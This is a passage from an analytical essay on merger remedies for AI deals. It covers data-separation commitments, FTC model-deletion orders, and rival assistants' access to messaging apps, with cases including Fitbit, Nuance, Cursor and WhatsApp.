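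The most important limit is in the EDPB's third scenario, where a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous. In that case, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it (paragraph 134). An authority can still punish the original processing, but the company may keep using a model that is better because of the data, which is the benefit that worried the Commission in the Fitbit case. Privacy law protects the people whose data a company used and is not meant to take away a competitive advantage.

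### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further by ordering companies to delete the models themselves, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to Student Privacy Compass's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

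The FTC's order against Everalbum has the most useful wording. Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, had used people's photos to develop facial recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC required it to destroy, within ninety days, any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount that one FTC commissioner called the order a course correction because the FTC had previously let offenders keep algorithms that got much of their value from "ill-gotten data".

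The FTC has since applied the remedy in very different cases. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the weight-loss company WW and its children's app Kurbo agreed in 2022 to pay $1.5 million and delete any models built with children's data, although the case was not really about the use of models. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Amazon's camera company Ring had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes orders based on how a company got its data from orders based on how it used a model, and treats the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as an expansion of the remedy.

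These orders show that an authority can order a company to delete a model and that the company can comply. They are weaker evidence that the remedy would work for Google. Everalbum's models came from one photo app, and the public evidence that they were deleted is the company's own report. A general model may serve many products, and deleting it would hurt customers who had nothing to do with the breach. The FTC was also responding to unlawful conduct, whereas Google is allowed to train a health coach on Fitbit data if it follows privacy law. A merger authority would therefore have to write any duty to delete models into the commitments before clearing the deal.

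### Audits every six months

Half-yearly audits are slow compared with how quickly companies release models. Suppose the trustee's audit periods end in mid-June and mid-December. Google approves the coach's access to the data on 20 December, trains the coach in January, tunes a general model on the coach's answers in February and releases that model in March. The trustee audits that approval in June and reports to the Commission by early July. By then the general model has been in use for about four months, and Google may already be training its successor.

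Models can also disappear between audits. Ahmed and colleagues finished testing their four chatbots in mid-September 2025, and by 29 November the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series was no longer available in Claude's own interface. A trustee who tested only the models in use on the day of an audit could miss some models altogether.

More frequent audits alone would not solve this. Annex 2 of the commitments requires Google to record how a service obtains, stores and deletes the data, but not what the service produces with them. In the example, the trustee could audit the coach every week and still find nothing about the general model.

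### What a promise about training would have to specify

A commitment on training would first have to define the models it covers. The test should be whether the company trained a model on protected data, because it is very hard to establish whether the model still contains the data. The "in whole or in part" wording from Everalbum is a good starting point, but applying it to every Google model would be excessive, since the Commission did not object to Google using the data in healthcare. The commitment could forbid advertising services to use any model trained, directly or through another model, on Fitbit data. Google would then have to check only the models its advertising business uses.

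The company would also have to keep data lineage records that list, for each model, the datasets used to train it, any earlier model whose weights the developers started from, and any model whose output they used for training. Advertising services could not use a model until its record was complete. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible when a trustee cannot prove from the outside that data are absent from a model. Like access logs, the records could be false, so the trustee would need to compare them with other evidence, such as the computing jobs that the company ran.

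Derived models need a separate rule, or a company could escape the promise by distilling a covered model into a new one. The rule should cover every generation of models, because the data's influence can pass from each one to the next. It should also allow for accidents, since people will post their coach's advice online and Google may later collect it with millions of other web pages. Annex A has a suitable standard for a similar problem. It covers data that Google "knowingly and intentionally" sends to others to get them back for advertising. Applied to training, that standard would exempt web pages collected by accident but still cover deliberate distillation.

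The promise has to state what happens if a covered model ends up in advertising. The company should stop using it there immediately. It could then have a fixed period, such as the ninety days in the Everalbum order, to delete the advertising version or replace it with one trained without the data. Unlearning should not count as deletion while the removed knowledge can return so easily. The promise should also state whether the company may use the old models in advertising once the commitments expire. Otherwise, Google could train models on ten years of readings and move them into advertising the day after the commitments end.

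The work needed to remove data from a model depends mainly on when they enter training. If Google trains a general model on Fitbit data from the beginning, it must repeat almost all of the training to remove them. If it uses them only to fine-tune a finished model, it can go back to the earlier version and lose much less of the training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Nief and colleagues used in their experiments, can separate the data more cleanly still. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, which the model adds to them. Removing these numbers restores the original model exactly.

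Google could therefore keep what it learned from Fitbit in a removable part of its health coach, as long as nobody trained another model on the coach's answers. It told the Commission in 2020 that preventing contamination would be extremely burdensome, which may have been true for recommendation systems that were already running. For a new model, an authority could ask for the separation before training starts, when it is easiest. The company would still have to accept either a general assistant that knows less about health or an advertising business that uses a different model from the rest of the company.

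## Would data separation work in deals for data-rich AI firms?

Data separation suited the Fitbit deal because Google could give up using the data for advertising and keep its other uses. In many AI deals, the buyer wants the data to train models, which is also the use that could put rivals at a disadvantage. An authority would then have to either forbid training, which removes much of the reason for the deal, or allow it and leave the harm in place.

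### What separation requires

A promise to keep data separate is a sound remedy only if it meets three conditions. It must be clear which records the promise covers. The buyer must be able to give up the harmful use of the data while keeping the useful one. And someone outside the company must be able to observe how it uses the data.

Fitbit's data could be identified because they came from known devices and apps. The European Commission found that Fitbit had not used the data for advertising, so advertising was distinct from the existing uses, and banning it took nothing away from Fitbit's products. Monitoring compliance was the weak point, because access logs do not show what an algorithm has learned.

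AI deals are most likely to fail over the distinction between permitted and forbidden uses of data. Suppose a buyer would pay up to €10 billion for an AI firm, including €7 billion for the use of its data to train the buyer's own models. The owners will not sell for less than €5 billion. If an authority forbids that training, the buyer will pay at most €3 billion and the deal will collapse. If the training were worth only €1 billion, the buyer would still pay up to €9 billion and the deal would survive.

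A deal's collapse is not always a bad result, but a condition that no buyer could accept is in effect a prohibition. An authority that imposes one should have the evidence needed to prohibit the deal.

### Microsoft and doctors' dictation

In April 2021 Microsoft agreed to pay almost $20 billion for Nuance, a US company whose software turns doctors' speech into text. Nuance had between 60% and 70% of the market for healthcare transcription software in the European Economic Area, and it trained its algorithms on recordings of doctors and the matching transcripts. Its European sales were too small for the ordinary EU thresholds, but the companies asked the European Commission to take the case because at least three member states could have reviewed it. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions on 21 December 2021, a year after the Fitbit decision (*Case M.10290*, 2021).

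The Commission reasoned that Microsoft's purchase of Nuance would not cost anyone access to medical speech recordings, because nobody traded them and Nuance did not share its own (paragraphs 150 and 163). Companies that needed recordings to train speech recognition got them from their own healthcare customers or partners (paragraph 162). Data protection law also limited what Microsoft could do with Nuance's data. Microsoft added that Nuance's contracts restricted the data's use and that it had little medical speech data of its own to combine with Nuance's.

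A software supplier complained that Microsoft could use Nuance's data to develop AI-driven insights about patients that rivals could not match. The Commission answered that a hospital's electronic health records held much broader data, that other software could read them, and that Microsoft did not control any health record system (paragraphs 278 and 279). It acknowledged that transcription software might also capture pauses, background sounds and corrections that never reach the record, but thought these mattered little to a hospital. This is a good answer for a company that makes hospital software, but a weaker one for a developer of speech recognition, who can learn a lot from a recording paired with the doctor's corrections.

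The Commission's treatment of privacy law in Nuance is hard to reconcile with its Fitbit decision. Both decisions describe the limits the GDPR sets in nearly the same words, but the Commission concluded in Fitbit that these limits did not remove the risk to rivals, while in Nuance it counted them as a reason not to worry. Market power better explains the different outcomes. Google already dominated the advertising market in which it would have used Fitbit's data. Nuance was already strong in medical transcription before Microsoft acquired it, but the Commission noted that the deal did not change its share (paragraph 271).

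In reviewing Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, the Commission concentrated on whether other companies would lose access to Nuance's recordings of doctors' speech, and gave much less attention to what Microsoft would gain from them. If that gain had worried the Commission, a ban on using the recordings in Microsoft's other models would have made more sense than a ban on all training, because the dictation software improves by learning from the recordings. Nuance's contracts may already have limited their use in other models, but the published decision leaves out the details, and a company can renegotiate a contract without asking a merger authority.

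### UnitedHealth and its rivals' claims

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, agreed in 2021 to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion, including debt. Change ran a clearinghouse, an electronic system that passes bills from doctors and hospitals to insurers, including UnitedHealth's competitors. If a rival had just begun to pay for a new kind of scan, UnitedHealth could learn this from the claims passing through Change and copy the policy before the rival had won any customers with it.

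The U.S. Department of Justice, joined by New York and Minnesota, sued to block UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare. It argued that UnitedHealth would gain both the legal right and a motive to use rivals' sensitive data, and that Change's data rights were the foundation of the merger. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), Judge Carl Nichols accepted that several of the government's allegations would raise serious questions if proven, but he ruled after a trial that the government had not proven them.

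The judge in the Justice Department's suit to stop UnitedHealth's deal wrote that the claim about data misuse rested on "speculation rather than real-world evidence", Healthcare Dive reported. UnitedHealth already had firewalls, internal rules that keep the data of its services business, Optum, away from its insurance business. Senior executives testified that sharing Optum's client data with the insurance side would go against company practice and damage its credibility. In the judge's view, the feared harm would be likely only if UnitedHealth broke its firewall policies, ignored its contracts and abandoned its business strategy. He also thought that as UnitedHealth's businesses grew, it had more reason to protect customers' data than to misuse them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge outlines holes in DOJ suit to stop UnitedHealth deal* (2022).

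This argument has some force, because Optum sells services to rival insurers and would lose business if they caught it passing on their secrets. Large insurers also have the money and expertise to investigate. Fitbit users could not punish Google in the same way, because an individual cannot find out whether her heart rate data influenced an advertisement.

But the firewalls were evidence of how UnitedHealth already behaved, not a remedy designed for the merger, so they had no Monitoring Trustee or half-yearly audits. Misuse would also be hard to detect, because an insurance manager who had read a rival's claims could set a slightly better price, which would look like ordinary competition.

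This deal comes closest of those here to meeting the requirements for separation. Each claim names the insurer, and processing a claim is different from studying a competitor's strategy. Given these facts, the European Commission might well have asked for binding commitments. In Fitbit, it accepted the Web API commitment after concluding only that harm to health apps "cannot be excluded", a much lower standard than the Justice Department had to meet in court.

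UnitedHealth completed the purchase in October 2022. As agreed, it sold ClaimsXten, Change's software for checking claims, to the private equity firm TPG for $2.2 billion. The government appealed on 18 November, according to case materials collected by Applied Antitrust, but dropped the appeal in 2023. No authority appears to have found since that UnitedHealth used the claims against rival insurers. In February 2024, however, criminals broke into Change's systems and stole data on about 190 million people. An internal firewall is not meant to keep out hackers, so the theft does not prove the judge wrong about UnitedHealth's motives.

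### OpenAI and Torch

OpenAI bought Torch, a startup with about four employees, in January 2026. Torch was building software to combine a person's scattered medical records and test results so an AI system could use them. Press reports put the price between roughly $60 million and $100 million. Both figures are below the $126.4 million US notification threshold at the time, and no authority appears to have reviewed the deal.

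Torch was so small that it is unlikely to have held many records, so OpenAI was probably paying for its software and the people who wrote it. The data would come later, from ChatGPT's users. A few days earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of its chatbot where people can connect their medical records. It said that it would store conversations there apart from others and would not use them to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products. OpenAI does not seem to have published separate terms for any records that Torch already held.

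OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT Health is a form of data separation, and it suggests that the remedy can work for some AI products. If a user asks what her cholesterol result means, the model can read the result and answer her without being trained on it. An auditor could also check whether any training run had used the stored health data, as long as the company logged its runs honestly.

OpenAI can abandon its promise, just as Google could have abandoned its public pledge about Fitbit data before the Commission made it binding. An authority reviewing a larger deal of this type could make such a promise binding with little burden on the buyer. It would first need a theory of harm, which for Torch would have to concern future data. The Commission's theory in Fitbit partly did so, since it counted Fitbit's ability to collect more data.

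### SpaceX and developers' code

Cursor, made by the startup Anysphere, is a coding assistant that lets developers write software with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later that year or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The companies also began a partnership to speed up model training. On 16 June SpaceX announced that it was exercising the option in an all-share deal, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

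The purchase took effect on 14 August. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the deal received the regulatory approval it needed, but doesn't name an authority. SatNews (2026) wrote the day before that reviews by "Federal trade authorities" were nearly complete, which suggests they were US agencies. No authority seems to have published its reasons or imposed conditions. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build.

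The companies used the data before the deal closed. In July they released Grok 4.5, which they had trained jointly on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. The data recorded how developers and AI agents worked together on real software. Competition law requires merging firms to act independently until they have clearance, and The Next Web's *xAI told staff to stop mingling with Cursor employees* reports that xAI told its staff to limit contact with Cursor while the deal was pending. The companies could restrict contact between employees, but a model trained on Cursor's data was already on sale by the closing date.

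This sequence causes two problems for an authority. A training ban that begins when the deal closes comes too late for Grok 4.5, so the remedy would have to cover existing models as well. The partnership also makes it harder to attribute the training to the merger. In Nuance, the Commission dismissed a complaint partly because Microsoft and Nuance were already developing the technology together (paragraph 271). By the same reasoning, SpaceX could have said that it would train on Cursor's data with or without the purchase. An authority could rightly answer that the option and the partnership belonged to one arrangement. Otherwise, any buyer could weaken a case against it by signing a data agreement first.

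Blocking the purchase might not have stopped the training either. SpaceX could instead have paid $10 billion for the joint work, and such a contract may fall outside merger control.

Cursor's Privacy Mode lets users keep their code out of training. According to Cursor's security terms, as quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, each request carries a marker for this setting. If the marker is missing, Cursor treats the user as having Privacy Mode on. A merger remedy could use such a marker to decide which data may enter a training set, and it should likewise exclude data with no marker.

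Observing what happens next is harder. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit released Grok Bot, an AI agent, in August. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but if Cursor's own engineers had to investigate where confidential data had gone, an outside trustee would probably have more trouble tracing it.

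Tools can also collect more than they need. SpaceX's AI unit already had a separate coding tool called Grok Build. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then, but customers had to take his word for it. Data can also leave through suppliers. In a breach that Cursor disclosed in the autumn, the attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to the supplier Fireworks, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

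Cursor's data most clearly fail the requirement of a distinction between uses, because training a better coding model both makes the data useful to developers and would give SpaceX an advantage over other AI companies. An authority could try to split the use by product, allowing Cursor to train its own coding model, Composer, on the data while forbidding SpaceX to train Grok on them. Developers would still get a tool that learned from their work. SpaceX would lose one of its main reasons for buying Cursor, though it would keep Cursor's customers, whom it also wanted. The split would also need a rule against training Grok on Composer's output, and it would be awkward to apply to models the two companies had trained together.

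It is doubtful that SpaceX's deal for Cursor needed such a remedy. SpaceX was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and according to The Next Web, its AI unit had seen limited adoption by businesses. The Commission's case against Google depended on Google's existing dominance in search advertising, whereas better data for a company that is behind may well increase competition. An authority would have had much more reason to worry if the leading supplier of coding models had bought Cursor, and separating the uses of the data would have been just as difficult.

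### Measuring Cursor's data

The four measures that the Commission applied to Fitbit's data also show fairly well what is unusual about Cursor's.

Trillions of tokens is a substantial amount even for a big model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. But there is no public count of users and days like the one the Commission used for Fitbit, and the total leaves out users with Privacy Mode on, who made up more than half of Cursor's users according to the security terms quoted in the forum thread. Large companies with valuable code are probably more likely to turn it on, so the data may be sparsest for the most sophisticated software.

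The variety of the data is harder to judge. They cover only software work, and the developers of Grok 4.5 added research papers and scientific and technical tasks to broaden the mix. Within software, though, the data are rich because they combine the code with a record of how an agent worked on it, including the failed attempts that a public code library usually leaves out.

Cursor's data have high velocity because new data arrive whenever somebody uses the tool. Velocity probably matters more for coding-agent data than for heart-rate data. A resting pulse from 2020 is still informative, but a record of how a developer corrected a 2024 AI model may reveal little about the mistakes of a 2026 model.

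The evidence is poorest on the value of the data. The $60 billion price also covered Cursor's staff, product and customers. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) suggests that Cursor's reach among expert software engineers attracted SpaceX. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had people using Cursor. The $10 billion alternative is perhaps a better guide to the value of the joint work, but it also covered more than data.

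None of the four measures accounts for whether a rival could obtain similar data. Cursor's data would matter much less if every AI company had its own equivalent.

### Is training data scarce?

The argument that AI companies can replace one another's data rests partly on what happened after Microsoft bought Nuance. The Commission found that developers of medical speech software got recordings from their own customers, and later events have supported this. Abridge, a US company whose software writes up conversations between doctors and patients, raised $300 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $5.3 billion, so Microsoft's ownership of Nuance's recordings evidently did not keep it out of the market.

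Some kinds of training also need less human data than before. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that had learned to reason by attempting problems with checkable answers, without first studying worked solutions written by people. A developer can produce such problems itself. Code suits this approach because a computer can run a program and test whether it works. Training on data does not use them up, so a hospital can license the same records to several developers unless it has promised one of them exclusivity.

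AI companies would not pay so much for specialised data if they could easily do without it. In October 2025 investors valued Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, at $10 billion. According to The Next Web, xAI offered its employees $420 each for their tax returns, to use as training data for Grok before the April 2026 tax deadline. AI companies can copy enormous amounts of text from the web, but real tax returns are private, and invented ones may lack the odd combinations that make real ones difficult.

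High prices show that data are useful, but not that they are irreplaceable. Expert data are expensive but easy to replace, since a rival can hire other doctors through Mercor or one of its competitors. Medical records are harder to get because of patient confidentiality and hospital contracts, although many hospitals hold similar records. Usage data such as Cursor's are the scarcest of the three. No contractor can write a convincing record of what thousands of developers did when an agent misunderstood them, and a company without a popular product cannot collect one.

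Even so, Cursor's data are scarce only for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own coding tools and can collect similar records if their users allow it, but a startup with a promising model and no users cannot. An authority that compares the buyer only with its largest rivals, as the Commission compared Fitbit with other makers of wearables, would conclude that substitutes exist. It would miss the effect on companies that have not yet entered the market, although paragraph 36 of the merger guidelines mentions entry.

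An authority can test this argument case by case by asking for an experiment. AI developers often train small versions of a model with and without a dataset to measure how much it contributes. The Commission had no such evidence about Fitbit. In a deal like Cursor's, it could require the buyer to run this comparison under an independent expert's supervision, and could then repeat it with data that a rival could buy. If the models trained with and without the target's data performed equally well, separation would be unnecessary. If the model without that data were much worse, the authority would have good evidence of harm, but a ban on training would then remove much of what the buyer was paying for.

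## Would the commitments work when the prize is a user base?

A ban on training would have limited what SpaceX could do with Cursor's data, but SpaceX would still have acquired Cursor's customers. Some AI developers may want a company mainly for its users. Commitments like Google's on Android could keep a popular app open to rival AI assistants, but they would not stop the buyer from giving its own assistant the best place in the app, which is probably the bigger advantage.

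### What a buyer gains from existing users

The first gain is distribution. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, has roughly 3 billion users, according to PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*. If one in twenty tried an assistant inside the app, the assistant would have 150 million users. A rival that spent €2 on advertising for each new user would pay €300 million to gain as many.

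The buyer can also make its assistant the default. Someone who wants help with a message can then press a button next to it, but to use a rival she has to open another app and paste the message in. Many people won't bother, even if the rival's answer would be slightly better.

The third gain is a continuing supply of conversations and feedback. If a user asks for a quiet restaurant and then has to rephrase the request, the developer learns that the first answer failed. A developer with more users sees more of these failures and can correct them sooner.

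Suppose an AI developer buys a messaging service and promises never to train on the messages the service holds at closing. The developer could still put its assistant on every user's screen, since that doesn't require the old messages, and the promise would not cover new conversations. Google's advertising ban in the Fitbit case is wider because it also covers readings that Google collects after the purchase. A similar ban could keep new conversations out of training, but it would not affect distribution or defaults.

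### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp for $19 billion shows how an authority can focus on data and miss what the users will be worth later. Facebook notified the deal in August 2014, and the European Commission cleared it that October without conditions. During the review, the Commission asked whether Facebook could match people's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts, because it might then use their activity on WhatsApp to target ads on Facebook. Facebook answered that it could not establish "reliable automated matching" between the accounts, as Pfeifle reports in *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*.

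In August 2016 WhatsApp published new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew this, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for misleading or incorrect information*. WhatsApp had decided to share the data for advertising, but this stopped in November 2016, according to The Drum's *Facebook to pay €110m for 'misleading' EU over $19bn WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

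On 18 May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.6% of the price it paid for WhatsApp, for providing misleading information about the takeover. It was the first such fine under the 2004 Merger Regulation, and the Commission took Facebook's cooperation into account when it set the amount (SCL, *Facebook Fined by EU Commission*). Margrethe Vestager called the fine "proportionate and deterrent" (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The clearance stood because the Commission had also assessed the deal in 2014 on the assumption that Facebook and WhatsApp accounts could be matched.

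The Commission fined Facebook for what the company had told it during the review. It could not have fined Facebook under merger law for linking the accounts, because Facebook had never promised to keep them apart. A binding commitment to keep the data separate would have made a difference in 2016, which is a good argument for the Commission's later decision to make Google's pledge about Fitbit data binding.

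Data separation would not have stopped Meta, formerly Facebook, from building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp in March 2025, because Meta can show people an assistant without knowing who they are on Facebook. In any case, a ten-year commitment dating from October 2014 would have expired five months earlier.

Nobody reviewing the deal in 2014 could reasonably have written a condition about AI assistants, but an authority reviewing a similar purchase by an AI developer today could be expected to write one, because offering its assistant to the acquired users would be an obvious reason for the developer to buy.

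### Meta shuts out rival assistants

In July 2025 the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by "imposing" its assistant on WhatsApp users. People could also use other companies' assistants on WhatsApp at the time, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. These assistants reached users through the WhatsApp for Business API, which companies such as airlines and shops use to connect their own systems to WhatsApp and answer customers.

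On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of this interface. The new clause, which the Italian Competition Authority quotes in its decision, barred AI providers from the service if AI was the main thing they offered, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". OpenAI could therefore not offer ChatGPT there. Companies could still use AI for secondary purposes such as automated customer support, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025).

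The Italian Competition Authority added the new terms to its case in November and ordered Meta in December to suspend them while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December. The complainants included the developer of Poke and the French startup Agentik, as GDN Online reports. Meta's ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. On 9 February, the Commission gave notice that it might order Meta to reverse the ban. The Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) gave the speed of AI markets as the reason to act before the case was over.

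Meta let rivals back into WhatsApp on 4 March, but for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, said it was too high for rivals to sustain but gave no figure. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order rests on findings "at first sight", which is all the law requires for interim measures, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

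The order lasts until the case ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. According to *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, the Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Hausfeld suggests that urgency may explain why the Commission relied on the ban on abuse of dominance rather than the Digital Markets Act, which it used a month later to open Android to rival assistants.

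Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* noted that when the five days had passed, nobody had publicly confirmed that Meta had restored access.

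Meta's argument that rivals can manage without WhatsApp is fairly strong for OpenAI, which has one of the best-known apps in the world, but much weaker for an unknown startup. The Commission was mostly concerned with such newcomers, although its order also benefits OpenAI.

The dispute has since spread to Britain, where the Commission's order does not apply. In November 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, for WhatsApp users there and cut off some competing agents. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 9 December and said it might require Meta to admit other companies' agents while it investigated, according to the Associated Press' *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026). Meta replied that there was "no reason" to intervene because people could find AI services in app stores, on websites and elsewhere.

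### The promise Meta made about Kustomer

Meta had already made a merger commitment about access to WhatsApp. In 2021 it notified the Commission of its plan to buy Kustomer, a US startup whose software helps companies manage conversations with their customers. Many of these conversations take place on Meta's WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. If Meta made these channels work badly with competing software, companies might switch to Kustomer.

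The Commission was more certain of this harm than of the harm involving health apps in the Fitbit case, which it said only that it could not exclude. In October 2021 it reached the preliminary view that there was "even a strong probability" that the deal would significantly impede competition, according to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2022). Meta offered commitments on 24 November and revised them within four weeks, after the Commission consulted the market. The Commission cleared the purchase on 27 January 2022. Bloomberg's *Meta Wins EU Approval for Kustomer Deal With Access Pledge* (2022) reported that the Commission had also examined whether the data Meta would get from Kustomer would harm rivals in advertising, but found no evidence of this. The Commission therefore had no need for a data silo.

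Meta made two promises, both for ten years and under a trustee's supervision. It would give competing suppliers of customer-service software free access to the public APIs of its messaging channels, on the same terms as everyone else. It would also give them what Tech Newsday calls "core API access parity", meaning the same features as Kustomer. If Meta improved a feature that Kustomer's customers used, it had to offer rivals an equivalent improvement. The same applied to any new feature that a sizeable proportion of those customers came to use, according to the European Commission's *Commission clears acquisition of Kustomer by Meta (formerly Facebook), subject to conditions*.

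Meta's Kustomer commitment is in one respect better than Google's Android commitment, because it measured rivals' access against that of Meta's own product, while the Android commitment mostly measures watchmakers' access against that of other app developers. But it protected only suppliers of customer-service software, because the Commission's theory of harm was about them. When Meta closed the WhatsApp interface to AI assistants in 2025, Luzia and Poke could not rely on it. The commitment has also had little testing, since Meta spun Kustomer off in 2023 and lost most of its reason to favour it.

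### A clause for an assistant in a messaging app

Suppose an AI developer bought a messaging service with a business interface like WhatsApp's. A clause modelled on Google's Android commitment could read:

> The buyer will let other companies' AI assistants reach users through the business interface, free of charge and on the same terms as its own assistant. It will not make the interface work worse for them than for its own assistant, or withhold from them any function it makes generally available to other businesses.

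Meta's ban of October 2025 would have breached the last sentence of the clause. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, made a similar comparison, noting that Meta had let AI assistants talk to WhatsApp users just as it lets online travel agents do. Under the clause, a rival would only have to show that it lacked access while travel agents still had it, without proving that the buyer was dominant or that the market was at risk.

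Such a clause could also work faster. The Commission's order came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban and almost five months after it took effect. Under the arbitration procedure in the Fitbit commitments, a complainant could get a preliminary ruling in about two and a half months.

The words "free of charge" would have ruled out Meta's fee as well. Requiring only equal treatment would not be enough, because a company could charge its own assistant the same fee as rivals and the money would stay in the company. At 5 cents an answer, a rival would pay the company about €15 a month for a user who asks ten questions a day, which could be most of what that user pays for a subscription.

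However, free access would leave the buyer to pay for carrying the messages. Meta's complaint about the load on its systems could be partly right, because someone may send an airline three messages a year and an assistant thirty a day. The clause could let the buyer recover the cost, provided that the trustee checked the calculation. This would make the clause more complicated, but it would be fairer than making every other business pay for the heaviest users.

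The clause also needs more legal protection than the Android one did. Degrading the Android API for watches would have hurt other developers too. A messaging company, however, runs its business interface on its own servers and knows which company sends each message, so it can exclude one type of business by changing its terms, as Meta did, without affecting the others. For the same reason, the buyer must not decide which companies count as AI providers.

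### Features only the owner's assistant has

The first serious gap is the exception that lets Google keep some features, such as a built-in Google Assistant, for its own watches. This limit is tolerable for watches because people buy a Garmin to measure their runs and can do without Google's assistant. In a messaging app, however, the assistant is the product rivals are trying to offer. If the buyer may keep its assistant's best features to itself, rivals get access to the app but have little chance of competing in it.

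For example, the buyer's assistant might summarise a group chat with 200 unread messages. A rival that people can reach only as a separate contact cannot do this unless the user copies the messages to it. The buyer has still complied with the clause, because both assistants have the same access to the business interface.

An authority could remove the exception and require the buyer to offer rivals every function of the app that its own assistant can use. That would be a much heavier obligation than Google accepted. It could make the buyer less willing to develop new functions, and it would raise a privacy problem, because a rival that summarises a group chat reads messages from people who never agreed to deal with it. The buyer could cite privacy to refuse access, sometimes legitimately and sometimes as an excuse, and I expect most disputes about the clause would be over these refusals.

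### Defaults and functions nobody has listed

The Android commitment does not cover defaults, so Google can still decide which of its products people see first. A clause copied from it would let the buyer put its own assistant at the top of every screen, while users would have to look for rival assistants.

The Commission's order against Meta has the same limit. It restores the terms from before 15 October 2025, but by then Meta AI had already been part of WhatsApp for about seven months. The Italian authority's proposed measures went further and would have barred changes to WhatsApp that "amplify the presence of Meta AI", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. A merger commitment could include such a rule, although people would disagree about whether a larger icon or a new shortcut breaks it.

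A choice screen would be easier to apply. The first time someone wanted help from an assistant, the app would show several in random order and remember the user's choice. Outsiders could check this by installing the app, without access to the company's logs, but someone would still have to do it. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission it would offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. It later left the choice screen out of a Windows update for 14 months, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

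The most drastic option is to forbid the buyer to build in its own assistant. That would protect rivals well, but for many buyers it would remove the reason for the purchase, just as a training ban would in a deal for data. A buyer that also wanted the messaging business might accept a ban of two or three years, which would give rivals time to win users before the buyer's assistant arrived.

New functions are the other difficulty. Google's list of ten things a watch must be able to do with a phone was reasonable because people already knew what watches did, but assistants change faster. Meta's October 2025 ban concerned chatbots that answer questions, and by November 2026 the dispute in Britain was about agents that act for the user. A list written for chatbots would probably have left out what an agent needs to book a table or pay a bill.

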